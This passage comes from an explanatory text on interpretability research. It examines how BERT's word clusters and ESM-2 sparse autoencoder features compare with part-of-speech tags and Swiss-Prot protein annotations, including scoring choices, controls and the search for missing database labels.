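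To account for such clusters, Sajjad and colleagues counted how many part-of-speech tags they had to combine to cover 90% of a cluster. For BERT-cased, one tag was enough for 13% of clusters, two for a further 11% and three for a further 14%. Three tags or fewer therefore explain only 38% of its clusters, although they write that combinations of three categories can explain a majority. The share exceeds half only for multilingual BERT (60%) and XLM-R (65%).

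Combining tags is also a weak way to explain a cluster. The place cluster passes if we allow "proper noun or adjective", but so would a cluster of surnames and colours. The combined tag describes the words' grammar but doesn't capture that they all relate to places.

Some unmatched clusters may not correspond to anything the model has learned. The algorithm has to put every occurrence in a cluster, even those far from all the others. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) used a density-based method instead, which leaves isolated tokens out. In the large language models it examined, about 65% of tokens fell into a cluster in early layers and about 40% in later ones. If BERT's representations are similar, many of the 1,000 clusters could include occurrences that don't belong to any natural group.

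### Clusters that people labelled by hand

Dalvi and colleagues asked people to interpret BERT's clusters without a fixed list of categories. They grouped about 210,000 word occurrences from the same news corpus into 1,000 clusters per layer, then chose 279 clusters at random from the last layer. Three annotators read the words in each cluster and the sentences they came from, then decided whether the cluster was meaningful. If it was, they gave it one or more labels, inventing new ones where necessary.

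They judged 243 of the 279 clusters (87%) to be meaningful. Only 30% of the last layer's 1,000 clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, and 10% matched a semantic tag. After Dalvi and colleagues merged the part-of-speech tags into nine, 50% of the clusters matched one. Many clusters that don't match a tag therefore still make sense to a reader.

The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This probably overstates how well they agreed independently, because it compares each annotator with consolidated answers that the annotators' own judgments helped determine. People are also good at finding something in common among a list of words, so it would help to know how often they do this with clusters from an untrained network.

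The annotators used 174 different labels, many of them finer than anything in a standard tag set. BERT separated animals into those that live on land, in the sea and in the air, and it separated footballers from baseball players. It also divided decimal numbers into percentages, as in "9.6 percent", and sums of money, as in "9.6 billion euros". The Penn Treebank tags both as cardinal numbers.

The split between percentages and money resembles the earlier example of two categories that contain the same words but have different neighbours, because separating them helps a masked model predict a hidden "percent" or "billion" next to the number.

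The two clusters of decimals were siblings, meaning the algorithm would have merged them if it had continued. Annotators judged that 142 of 187 pairs of siblings (76%) would also be meaningful when combined, as with American and British rock bands. Whether BERT seems to have a feature for "percentage" or only for "decimal number" therefore depends partly on when the researcher stops the algorithm.

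Of the 174 labels, 152 were semantic and only one was syntactic, for words that begin a sentence. The method favoured semantic labels, so this count doesn't establish that BERT's last layer contains almost no syntax. The instructions asked annotators to consider meaning before syntax when labelling clusters. Dalvi and colleagues had also removed closed-class words such as "the" and "of", and words that occurred more than ten times, so names and specialised terms were more likely to remain than the words that carry most of English grammar.

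Other clusters reflected social associations in the training text. One grouped "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that didn't mention anyone's sex. No standard tag set has a category for this grouping, so anyone who only compared BERT with such tag sets would miss it.

In a preliminary experiment, Dalvi and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of neurons that could identify a category. They needed 74 neurons for the semantic tag "person" but only 19 for one of the finer labels, "Muslim names". This may mean the finer category is closer to how BERT organises names. But the two categories came from different datasets, and a narrow category might simply be easier to distinguish from other words.

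Dalvi and colleagues covered only part of one layer because labelling by hand is slow. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applied a similar method to models of computer code and used a language model as an annotator alongside a list of predefined categories.

### Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tags

The worked example suggested that training on labels should make a model separate categories that it doesn't need to separate for masked prediction. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) tested how changing the training task affects clusters. They formed 600 clusters per layer before and after fine-tuning. A match required a 95% overlap and more than five different words.

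In the original BERT, no more than 23% of the clusters in any layer matched a part-of-speech tag. After fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, the figure reached almost 84%, and the last six layers had changed the most. This is much better evidence about the role of the training objective than a comparison of BERT with XLNet, because the architecture, tokenizer and initial weights stayed the same. BERT's upper layers could evidently have been organised by part of speech, but masked prediction had not produced that organisation.

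Even after fine-tuning, BERT's clusters are mostly pure subdivisions of the tags rather than one cluster per tag. With 600 clusters and 48 tags, each tag would have more than ten clusters on average.

Hawasly and colleagues obtained a lower figure for a BERT model fine-tuned on the same task, with 47.8% of clusters matching in the last layer. They used the same clustering algorithm, number of clusters and threshold. The text may explain some of the difference. The labels may also matter, since Durrani and colleagues took theirs from BERT-based taggers. Such a tagger and a BERT model fine-tuned for tagging are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake would count as agreement.

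| Clustering of part-of-speech-tuned BERT, last layer | Word occurrences | Clusters that match a tag (%) | Tags with a matching cluster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging pairs of clusters | 245,000 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| K-means | 245,000 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3 | 75.5 |

K-means, the other algorithm in the table, assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Switching to K-means raised the match by 12 points on the same data, and adding more text raised the match by another 8. All three rows use the same model, so a difference of 20 points between two studies need not come from their models.

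Fine-tuning can also change how the models rank. In the original ConceptX results, RoBERTa and XLM-R matched part-of-speech tags more often than BERT-cased did. After fine-tuning on the tags, BERT-cased had the highest match rate of the three, at 68.3%, compared with 56.8% for RoBERTa and 56.3% for XLM-R.

### Fine-tuning on other labels

Durrani and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Parts of speech are not much help in this task, and the share of clusters that matched a part of speech fell below 5% in BERT's final layers. The lower layers changed less, and BERT's average over all layers fell from 17.6% to 11.2%. The other tag sets showed the same pattern.

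| Model | Semantic tags: before (%) | Semantic tags: after (%) | Phrase tags: before (%) | Phrase tags: after (%) | CCG supertags: before (%) | CCG supertags: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.5 | 17.0 | 27.3 | 21.4 | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| XLM-R | 22.6 | 18.0 | 22.1 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 15.2 |
| ALBERT | 27.3 | 5.3 | 32.6 | 8.2 | 25.6 | 4.1 |

ALBERT changed most, probably because all its layers share the same weights. It can't adapt its upper layers to a new task without altering the lower ones.

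The "before" figures are much higher than those of Sajjad and colleagues, who found that at most 7% of any model's clusters matched a phrase tag. Here 27.3% of BERT's clusters do, even with a stricter threshold. The main reason is probably the different text. Film reviews have a smaller vocabulary than news, and common words such as "the", which usually begins a noun phrase, can easily form pure clusters if researchers don't limit each word to ten occurrences.

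New clusters appeared in the upper layers after fine-tuning. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its word occurrences came from positive reviews, and defined negative clusters in the same way. The original models had neither kind. In fine-tuned BERT, negative clusters dominated the last two layers, and in ALBERT clusters of both kinds appeared from layer 3 onwards. Fine-tuning on hate-speech detection similarly produced clusters for toxic and non-toxic posts.

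They found no such clusters after fine-tuning on a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The answer depends on how the two sentences relate, so there is no reason for individual words to cluster by it. A model can therefore learn a label well without forming word clusters that match it.

The positive and negative clusters seem to have some connection to the model's decisions. Durrani and colleagues added words from the most effective negative clusters in the last layer, one at a time, to the start of reviews that the model had classified as positive. This changed the prediction 43.4% of the time for BERT and 77.2% of the time for ALBERT. However, adding a word doesn't alter the cluster, and strongly negative words might change many predictions regardless of how the model groups them.

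Part-of-speech information can remain in a model after its part-of-speech clusters disappear. Durrani and colleagues cite earlier probing work by Merchant and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers without erasing information about linguistic phenomena. The clusters can still disappear because clustering depends mostly on the most prominent differences between representations. After fine-tuning on reviews, part of speech is much less prominent, but a probe may still be able to recover it.

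### Masked and left-to-right training

Fine-tuning shows that changing the objective can reorganise a model's clusters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of masking. Masked prediction has a lot in common with ordinary left-to-right prediction. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes left-to-right training as a special case of masking in which everything to the right of the target is hidden. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) shows that idealised versions of the two objectives differ only in the context available for each prediction.

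Left-to-right models also form clusters that match parts of speech. Hawasly and colleagues applied K-means to Llama-2-7B, a left-to-right model, and found that 27.5% of its clusters at layer 20 matched a tag at the 95% threshold. This is slightly more than the highest figure that Durrani and colleagues report for the original BERT, so a model doesn't need masked training to match tags this well. The comparison doesn't show that left-to-right training produces a better match, because the two models also differ in size and training text, and the researchers used different clustering methods.

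The selection of words also affected Llama's results. When Hawasly and colleagues left out words that occurred fewer than 5 times or more than 1,000 times, the match fell to 22.2%, and the share of tags with a matching cluster fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. Some tags, such as those for determiners, apply mainly to very common words, so removing these words would make the tags hard to match whatever the model had learned.

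*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compared masked and left-to-right models of equal size, at 210 million and 610 million parameters, on labelled tasks. At the smaller size, the best masked model averaged 85.1 on three sentence-classification tasks, and the left-to-right model averaged 82.8. The gap was about 5 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but on sentiment the left-to-right model scored within the range of the masked models.

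This is a fairer comparison than BERT against ELMo or XLNet, but it measures task performance after further training on labels. As we saw with XLNet, a model can perform better on tasks even when its clusters match the labels less well, so we can't use these scores to determine which model's clusters are closer to the labels.

Even clustering these models wouldn't completely isolate the effect of masking, because the objectives differ in the number of predictions as well as in the context. With 30% masking, a model predicts 30% of the tokens in each pass over a text, while a left-to-right model predicts nearly all of them. The left-to-right model therefore makes about three times as many predictions on the same text, and matching the number of predictions would mean training the masked model on more text.

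In "rose by 9.6 percent", a masked model can use "percent" when it represents "9.6", but a left-to-right model can't, because the word comes later. Its representation of "9.6" can reflect whether the number is a percentage or an amount of money only if earlier text indicates which it is. We would therefore expect left-to-right models to separate percentages from money less cleanly at the number itself, but to match the Penn Treebank's single tag for numbers no worse under a purity test.

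## Protein features finer and broader than Swiss-Prot labels

Swiss-Prot annotations specify positions in the protein sequence, so researchers can check residue by residue whether a feature and a label coincide. Simon and Zou did this for all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Their study, InterPLM, later appeared in *Nature Methods*, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

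### How InterPLM decides that a feature matches a label

For each layer, Simon and Zou trained 20 sparse autoencoders with different settings on representations of five million protein sequences. Each autoencoder has 10,240 features. They scaled each feature's activations to between 0 and 1 by dividing them by the feature's highest activation on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins.

They took their labels from the same 50,000 proteins, using half for validation and half for testing. They kept a label only if it appeared in more than 10 separate instances or on more than 1,500 residues in the validation half. The comparison covered 433 labels, including domains, active sites, zinc fingers and disulfide bonds.

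For each feature and label, Simon and Zou tried activation thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the one with the highest F1. This produced about 22 million scores per layer, so some pairs would probably score well by luck. They therefore counted a pair as a match only if its F1 exceeded 0.5 on both the validation proteins and the test proteins. The second check should remove most lucky matches. However, they sampled the proteins at random, so close relatives could end up in both sets, and a feature could pass even if it doesn't recognise the domain in unfamiliar proteins.

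The Swiss-Prot labels also influenced which autoencoders the researchers analysed. For each layer, they kept the autoencoder whose best features had the highest average F1 on part of the validation set, so the published autoencoders matched the labels better than the 19 alternatives did.

### Two residues in a recombinase domain

Tyrosine recombinases are enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA, and feature 7653 is the one that marks just two conserved positions in their domain. From its precision of 1.0 and recall of 0.011, we get

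$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1.0 \times 0.011}{1.0 + 0.011} \approx 0.02$$

By this score, the feature is almost unrelated to the label, yet it could be very useful for predicting masked residues. Knowing that a masked residue lies at a conserved position may nearly determine the amino acid, whereas knowing only that it lies somewhere in a recombinase domain narrows down the options just a little. Nobody has measured this for feature 7653, but we would expect it from the mutual-information argument.

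Simon and Zou wanted a score that would recognise such features, so they counted recall by domain:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{domains with at least one active residue}}{\text{all domains with the label}}$$

Precision was still counted by residue. Feature 7653 activates in every recombinase domain in the test set, so its recall and F1 both rise to 1.0.

The invented features below show what this change does. The label covers 50 domains of 200 residues each.

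| Where the feature is active | Precision | Recall by residue | F1 by residue | Recall by domain | F1 by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two residues in every domain | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every residue in every domain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every residue in half the domains | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Two residues in every domain, and 100 residues elsewhere | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

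The correction removes the penalty for marking only a few residues of a long domain. But a feature that marks two residues can now get the same perfect score as one that marks the whole domain. A score of 0.67 could come from a feature for half the family, which is finer than the label, or from one that is active as often outside the label as inside it. Reporting precision and both kinds of recall would distinguish all four cases.

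Counting by domain also favours long labels. A feature active on a random 1% of residues would hit about 87% of 200-residue domains, but only 1% of single-residue sites. Its low precision would still prevent a match, because an F1 above 0.5 requires a precision above one third even with perfect recall. But a moderately precise feature can reach an F1 of 0.5 more easily on a domain than on a short motif.

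The result also depends on what counts as one instance of a label. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), a study of a structure-prediction model, uses the same kind of recall and treats every unbroken run of labelled residues as a domain. Its test set has 25 runs for disulfide bonds, averaging 47 residues. A disulfide bond joins two cysteines, so the label probably covers the whole stretch between them. A feature could then be counted as finding the bond if it activated on any residue in that stretch.

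*ProtSAE* (2025) cites Simon and Zou for its F1 score but calculates recall in the ordinary way rather than by domain, so its scores aren't comparable with theirs.

Features that mark small parts of a domain seem to be common in other models too. *RumiFold* (2026) trained autoencoders on the internal representations of a protein-folding model and compared the features with Swiss-Prot. Most features that matched a label detected a family or domain and activated on a few residues of each member.

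### The same model scored residue by residue

Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features of the same ESM-2 model with UniProt annotations without correcting recall. They point out that features learned through masked language modelling may not match curated labels, so they counted a feature and a label as associated if either precision or recall exceeded 0.8, rather than requiring a high F1.

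| Activation threshold | Pairs with precision above 0.8 | Pairs with recall above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 262 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 234 |
| 1.00 | 133 | 61 |

(They didn't rescale the activations to run from 0 to 1, so these thresholds differ from Simon and Zou's.)

They found 395 different pairs in all, exactly the sum of 133 and 262, which implies that no pair passed both tests, even at different thresholds. So none of this autoencoder's features closely matches a label when recall is calculated over residues.

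A higher threshold can also make features look much finer. At a threshold of 0.01, nearly all the associations have high recall and low precision, but at 1.00, more than two thirds have low recall and high precision. Some features are probably weakly active across a broad category and strongly active on a small part of it, so "finer" and "broader" describe a feature at a given threshold.

Villegas Garcia and Ansuini also checked how often each feature was active on residues without the label, which rules out features that are active everywhere. One feature they consider genuinely broader, feature 610, activates on various types of zinc finger, which the annotations list separately.

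### Three features with the same beta-barrel label

Simon and Zou also grouped features with similar decoder directions. Three features in one group match the label for the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, which bacteria use to take in nutrients through their outer membrane. The features' F1 scores are 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The highest-scoring feature, number 1503, is specific to these receptors, while the other two respond to beta barrels more generally.

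If the recall of each feature is 1, we can work out its precision from its F1:

$$P = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

This gives precisions of about 0.996, 0.66 and 0.44. These are the lowest values consistent with the scores, because a feature with lower recall would need higher precision to reach the same F1. If the lowest-scoring feature has a precision of 0.44, it still counts as a match even though more than half of its activations fall outside the label.

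Three ESM-2 features match the label for TonB-dependent receptors, but two of them detect beta barrels more generally. Someone who read only the list of matches would mistake all three for TonB-dependent receptor detectors. The labels that Simon and Zou matched include none for beta barrels in general, so a feature for barrels of all kinds can only match a label for one kind or stay unmatched.

Feature 1503 may be finer than the barrel label, despite its near-perfect score. Simon and Zou used a language model to write descriptions of some features, and it described this one as activating on the loops outside the cell that bind nutrients. The score doesn't rule this out, because recall counts a barrel as found if a single residue in it is active.

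*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) also trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2 and concluded that the model combines generic features with family-specific ones.

### Different parts of one kinase binding site

Another group of features responds to the binding site of protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. One feature activates on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, the part of the chain central to the reaction. Two others activate on different regions close to the loop. Each of the three activates above 0.8 on the proteins that activate the others most strongly, so they seem to respond to similar kinases but at different positions.

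An annotator who labels the whole kinase domain doesn't distinguish between these positions, but distinguishing them probably helps a model predict masked residues, as in the recombinase domain. Setlur and colleagues use geometry to describe such differences among features.

Features in a group can also differ in which proteins activate them. Simon and Zou describe three that activate on glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. One of them barely responds to the proteins that activate the other two most strongly. When all three respond to the same protein, they activate mainly on different but neighbouring regions.

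### How much the labels cover

Simon and Zou put the ordinary neurons of ESM-2 through the same test.

| | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Most matches in any layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Matches as a share of the number per layer | 14% | 25% |
| Different labels matched | 15 | 143 |

The best layer of features has 55 times as many matches as the best layer of neurons, but it also has 32 times as many candidates, so its match rate per candidate is less than twice as high. The number of different labels matched is better evidence that features separate concepts that neurons mix together, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match different labels. The scoring also put neurons at a disadvantage because it counted a neuron as active only when its value was high. A neuron that marks a domain with a strongly negative value could hardly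 match that domain's label.

The 2,548 matches make up a quarter of the layer's features, but the preprint also says that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of features across layers. The lower figure may be an average over layers. Alternatively, the 2,548 may count a feature twice if it matches two labels, because the methods section describes counting pairs of features and labels. The totals may also differ between versions. Simon and Zou's bioRxiv abstract refers only to "thousands" of features per layer and "hundreds" of concepts.

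Simon and Zou matched features to 143 of the 433 labels they tested, and 97 of those 143 are domains. One layer has 2,548 matches, an average of at least 17 features per matched label. Some of these features may be near-duplicates, but the kinase features suggest that others mark different parts of the same domain.

The list of matched labels has no general label for helices, strands or turns, although these were tested. ESM-2 may still have features for them. In the data for *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary*, Swiss-Prot labels about 6% of residues as helix. In a second set of proteins, the figure is 37% using DSSP, a program that works out secondary structure from atom positions. If both figures applied to the same proteins, a perfect helix feature would have a precision of about 0.17 against Swiss-Prot. Even with perfect recall, its F1 would be 0.29,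 below the 0.5 needed for a match.

An open review of the preprint on PREreview asked why most examples come from layer 4 when layer 5 seems to have more matches, and why Simon and Zou studied only the smallest ESM-2 model. Model size made a large difference when Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same scoring to models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They used 476 labels and the same dictionary size for both. Each range in the table covers two types of autoencoder.

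| | 8 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labels matched, out of 476 | 72–95 | 233 |
| Domain labels matched | 20–28% | 75–76% |
| Motif labels matched | 5–8% | 14–16% |

A better predictor can therefore match many of the labels that the smallest model misses, but half of the labels remained unmatched in the larger model. Domains matched better than motifs, perhaps partly because recall was scored by domain, which makes long labels easier to match.

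### The shuffled-weight control

A sparse autoencoder might find features that match Swiss-Prot labels simply because of regularities in protein sequences, even if the language model had learned nothing. To test this, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and bias vectors, removing the arrangement that training had produced. They then trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model's representations and repeated the comparison.

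None of the shuffled model's features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds corresponded closely to a single type of amino acid. This makes sense because scrambled layers can still preserve the identity of each amino acid, just as the untrained layers in Hewitt and Liang's probing experiment preserved the identity of each word. But recognising a kinase domain requires combining information from many residues in a particular way, and the scrambled network has lost the weights that did this.

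The shuffled-model control is convincing evidence that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned and that the scoring method doesn't produce them by chance. Although the shuffled model got only 6 autoencoder settings per layer instead of 20, this can't plausibly explain a drop from thousands of matches to none. But a feature for one amino acid is not evidence of learning, no matter how well it matches.

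Shuffling destroys everything the model learned, so the control can't show which training objective the matches depend on. The test is also easy to pass. Comparison with a model stopped early in training would be harder to pass, because that model would have learned some sequence patterns but perhaps not whole domains.

### Do unmatched features point to new biology?

Even in the layer with the most matches, at least three quarters of the features match no label. Simon and Zou conclude that ESM-2 has learned coherent concepts missing from existing annotations, and suggest that some of its features could lead biologists to unrecognised motifs. This may be true, but a feature can also fail to match for several more ordinary reasons.

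Simon and Zou's quantitative test left out Swiss-Prot's labels for transmembrane regions, DNA-binding regions and sequence repeats, as well as facts about whole proteins, such as the reaction an enzyme catalyses. A feature that marked every transmembrane region perfectly would therefore probably count as unmatched. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini did include the transmembrane label and report features associated with it in the same model, so such features may well exist.

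Other unmatched features may represent single amino acids, like those in the shuffled model. Some may represent nothing. In Villegas Garcia and Ansuini's autoencoder, 573 of 3,200 features never activated on a large sample of residues. Missing annotations can also cause a good feature to fall below the threshold, as the helix example suggests.

The unmatched features that Simon and Zou describe in detail mostly correspond to known biology that lacks a suitable positional label. Examples include the glycosyltransferase group and feature 8386, which responds to a hexapeptide beta helix, a named structure with no Swiss-Prot annotation. These cases show that ESM-2 has learned patterns outside the labels used in the test. To show that a pattern is new, a researcher would first have to rule out the other annotations and databases, then find out what the residues do.

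### Checking machine-written descriptions

Simon and Zou also tried to interpret features without a fixed list of labels. For each of 1,200 features, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, a table of about 40 proteins. The table included each protein's Swiss-Prot record, how strongly it activated the feature, and which residues were most active. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used that description and the Swiss-Prot records of different proteins to predict how strongly those proteins would activate the feature.

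The median correlation between the activation predicted from a feature's description and its actual activation was 0.72. How well a description predicted activation was only weakly correlated (0.11) with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This is the study's best evidence that unmatched features follow regular patterns.

But the test is easier than it may seem, because Claude predicted only the highest activation in each protein, not where it occurred. The description "activates on kinases" might do as well as one with the right two residues, so the test can't distinguish the three kinase features if they respond to the same proteins. Simon and Zou also deliberately chose proteins with a wide range of activations, including ten with none, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than with randomly chosen proteins. They excluded features that activated strongly on too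 few proteins, so we can't conclude much about the rarest features from this result.

The descriptions aren't independent of curated knowledge either. When Claude wrote a description and when it made predictions, its input included the protein names, families and functions that curators had recorded. A pattern that none of these records reflects might be new, but it would be hard to describe or predict in this way.

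*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter check on features from a structure-prediction model. It breaks each machine-written description into separate claims and tests them on residues. According to one description, a feature responds to glycines in coils, the irregular stretches between helices and strands. The feature's active residues fit this claim 1.85 times as often as residues in general, but only 1.13 times as often as other glycines. Most of the apparent preference for coils arose because glycines often occur there. For another feature, the claim about context failed in a comparison limited to prolines.

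This kind of check matters more as machine-written descriptions become common. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for a much larger protein model. A language model can produce a plausible description for any feature, so having a description doesn't mean that a feature has a clear meaning.

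### Features that help to predict masked residues

A close match to a category doesn't make a feature more useful for predicting masked residues. Simon and Zou tested this with two sets of features related to glycine. One set responds to almost any glycine and closely matches the category "glycine", with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. The other set is finer than the category and responds to glycines that recur at every third position, as they do in collagen.

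Researchers gave ESM-2 the sequence MGPP_PP, with a mask three positions after the glycine. They then raised the activations of either the periodic features or the general glycine features at the glycine only. Raising the periodic features made glycine more likely at the masked position, consistent with the collagen pattern. Raising the general glycine features affected the prediction only at the glycine itself. In longer sequences with several masks, the effect of the periodic features extended over several repeats before fading.

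So the finer features helped fill the gap, and the features that best fit the simple category did not. Simon and Zou caution that they tried only a few simple sequences. They also set the activations by hand, and the model may use these features differently when it processes a natural protein.

Broader features can also affect predictions. Villegas Garcia and Ansuini chose the two features with the highest recall for zinc fingers, without requiring that most of the features' activations fall inside the zinc-finger label. When they raised both features while generating 180 short sequences, an annotation tool found 24 regions that resembled known zinc fingers. It found 3 when they raised only one of the features, and none when they used the unmodified model or raised randomly chosen features.

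## Using features to find gaps in protein databases

Swiss-Prot is incomplete, so some of a feature's apparent false positives probably fall on real domains and binding sites that no curator has recorded. Simon and Zou proposed using these apparent false positives to find missing annotations.

### What an activation outside a label can mean

A feature that matches the kinase-domain label may also activate on a protein that lacks the label. The protein may have a kinase domain that Swiss-Prot doesn't list. The feature may instead be broader than the label and respond to a shape that kinases share with other proteins. Or the activation may be an error, perhaps because a short stretch of the sequence resembles part of a kinase by chance.

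The other proteins that activate the feature give a first indication of whether an annotation is missing. If 199 of the 200 proteins that activate it have the label, a missing annotation is a plausible explanation for the last one. It is a poor explanation for unlabelled proteins that activate the more general beta-barrel features, and labelling all of these proteins as TonB-dependent receptors would add errors to the database.

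Other evidence must come from outside the model. A second database can show whether someone else has found a kinase domain in the protein. Comparing the protein's 3D structure with those of known kinases can show whether it folds like a kinase, even if its sequence looks unfamiliar. Only an experiment can show that it attaches phosphate groups to other proteins. An experiment might also show that a protein with an intact kinase fold has lost this ability, in which case it would be correct to label the domain as a kinase domain but not to label the protein as an active kinase.

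*RumiFold* treats its label scores as lower bounds because some annotations are missing. This is right for precision, but not always for recall or F1. Suppose a feature activates on 90 of 100 labelled domains and on 10 unlabelled ones, which gives a precision, recall and F1 of 0.90. If all ten unlabelled domains are real, precision rises to 1. But if curators have also missed another 40 domains where the feature is inactive, recall falls to 100/150, or 0.67, and F1 falls to 0.80.

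### The Nudix, peptidase S1 and binding-site cases

Feature 939 in Simon and Zou's autoencoder activates on a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions in a family of enzymes. Every protein that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, except one (UniProt accession B2GFH1). The sequence around its active residue closely resembled the labelled motifs, and Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the protein in InterPro.

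Feature 436 activates on peptidase S1 domains, which occur in protein-cutting enzymes such as trypsin. Simon and Zou found a protein that activated the feature but had no label for this domain in Swiss-Prot, although InterPro lists an S1 domain for it.

A missing label is the best explanation in both cases. However, Simon and Zou report only that InterPro places the motif or domain somewhere in the protein, not that it includes the residues that activate the feature. Comparing the positions could settle this. The features also don't supply a complete annotation, so a curator would still have to find the boundaries some other way. Feature 939 marks one residue of a longer motif, and feature 436 marks about 80 residues of a domain that is usually more than 200 long.

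The third case is more speculative. Feature 9046 activates on bacterial glycosyltransferases, next to the residues that bind a magnesium ion and a sugar carrier called UDP-GlcNAc. Most of the proteins that activate it have no annotated binding sites, although the text of their records suggests that they use UDP-linked sugars. Simon and Zou noted where the annotated sites in one protein lay relative to the residues where the feature activates, then proposed sites at the corresponding positions in an unannotated protein.

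This assumes that the residues where the feature activates are the same distance from the binding sites in both proteins. An extra amino acid in between would shift a proposed site to the wrong residue. Simon and Zou say that the proposed sites still need validation, and no second database confirms them. A useful feature can also fail a position-by-position test. This one activates beside the binding residues, not on them, so its precision against the binding-site label could be zero even in the annotated protein.

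Simon and Zou write that false positives "often indicate missing annotations", but support this with selected examples. Estimating how often false positives indicate missing annotations would require checking a random sample of them, including those from features with low precision.

In an open review on PREreview, the reviewers asked whether the features were needed. Biologists usually annotate a new protein by running BLAST, a program that finds similar sequences in a database, and comparing the matches' annotations. The reviewers asked why this hadn't worked for the Nudix protein, and whether UniProt's automatic annotation already covered it. They also asked whether the proteins that activate feature 9046 simply have similar sequences. If BLAST would have found the same gaps, the features would still identify them correctly but would add little to existing methods.

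### When the second database relies on the same evidence

InterPro combines models from several databases, and most of these models describe the typical sequence of a family or domain. ESM-2 also learns from sequences, and Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns of residues that evolved together. When feature 939 and InterPro agree, they may be detecting the same pattern. Their agreement is enough to support the Nudix label, because a Nudix box is a sequence motif, but it is much weaker evidence that the protein works as a Nudix enzyme.

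Haptoglobin, a protein in human blood, has a peptidase S1 domain but lacks residues needed to cut other proteins. Its sequence and overall shape resemble those of working enzymes. A feature for S1 domains could therefore activate on it, and a second database could confirm the domain, but neither would show that haptoglobin can cut proteins. The PREreview reviewers suggested a relevant test, which is to see whether a feature's activation changes on related proteins that have lost the function.

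The databases also share some of their sources, since PROSITE, whose profiles supply many of Swiss-Prot's domain labels, is one of InterPro's member databases. A label that appears in InterPro but not in Swiss-Prot may therefore reflect a different threshold or an unfinished rule rather than a separate discovery. According to *WASP*, a method for predicting function from structure, genome annotation relies mainly on sequence similarity or on experiments that disable genes. Even in yeast and *E. coli*, which are heavily studied, over 30% of gene products have no annotated molecular function.

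### Matching a feature at the right level

In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) extended the search for gaps to a whole dictionary of 10,240 features. They matched features against more than 20 annotation sources, compared the structures of the regions where each feature was active, and used a language model to write descriptions.

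Some of these sources use hierarchical codes, including CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. According to *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models*, CATH labels each domain at four levels: class, architecture, topology and homologous superfamily. In the code 3.40.50.720, the 3 stands for domains that mix helices and strands, 40 for a particular layered arrangement, 50 for the Rossmann fold and 720 for a superfamily that binds the molecule NAD(P). Superfamily 3.40.50.300 has the same topology but a different evolutionary origin or function.

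A feature that responds to the Rossmann fold would look too broad if we compared it only with superfamilies. The invented counts below are for a feature that activates on 100 domains.

| Level | Domains with the code | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superfamily 3.40.50.720 | 80 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Topology 3.40.50 | 120 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
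| Architecture 3.40 | 300 | 97 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Class 3 | 600 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

As with merged part-of-speech tags, precision can't fall as the codes get shorter, so a test based on precision alone would favour the class, even though we learn very little about the feature from it. F1 is highest at the topology level, where 35 of the feature's 40 activations outside superfamily 720 no longer count as errors. The other five are worth checking for missing annotations.

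The method still depends on the four levels that curators have defined, and a feature for a small part of the fold would be finer than any of them. Silberg and colleagues report that some features represent finer patterns than those in existing databases, which makes it possible to identify sub-domains.

### Checking the shape

To compare the structures of two active regions, a program matches up their atoms and rotates one region onto the other. A common measure of the remaining difference is

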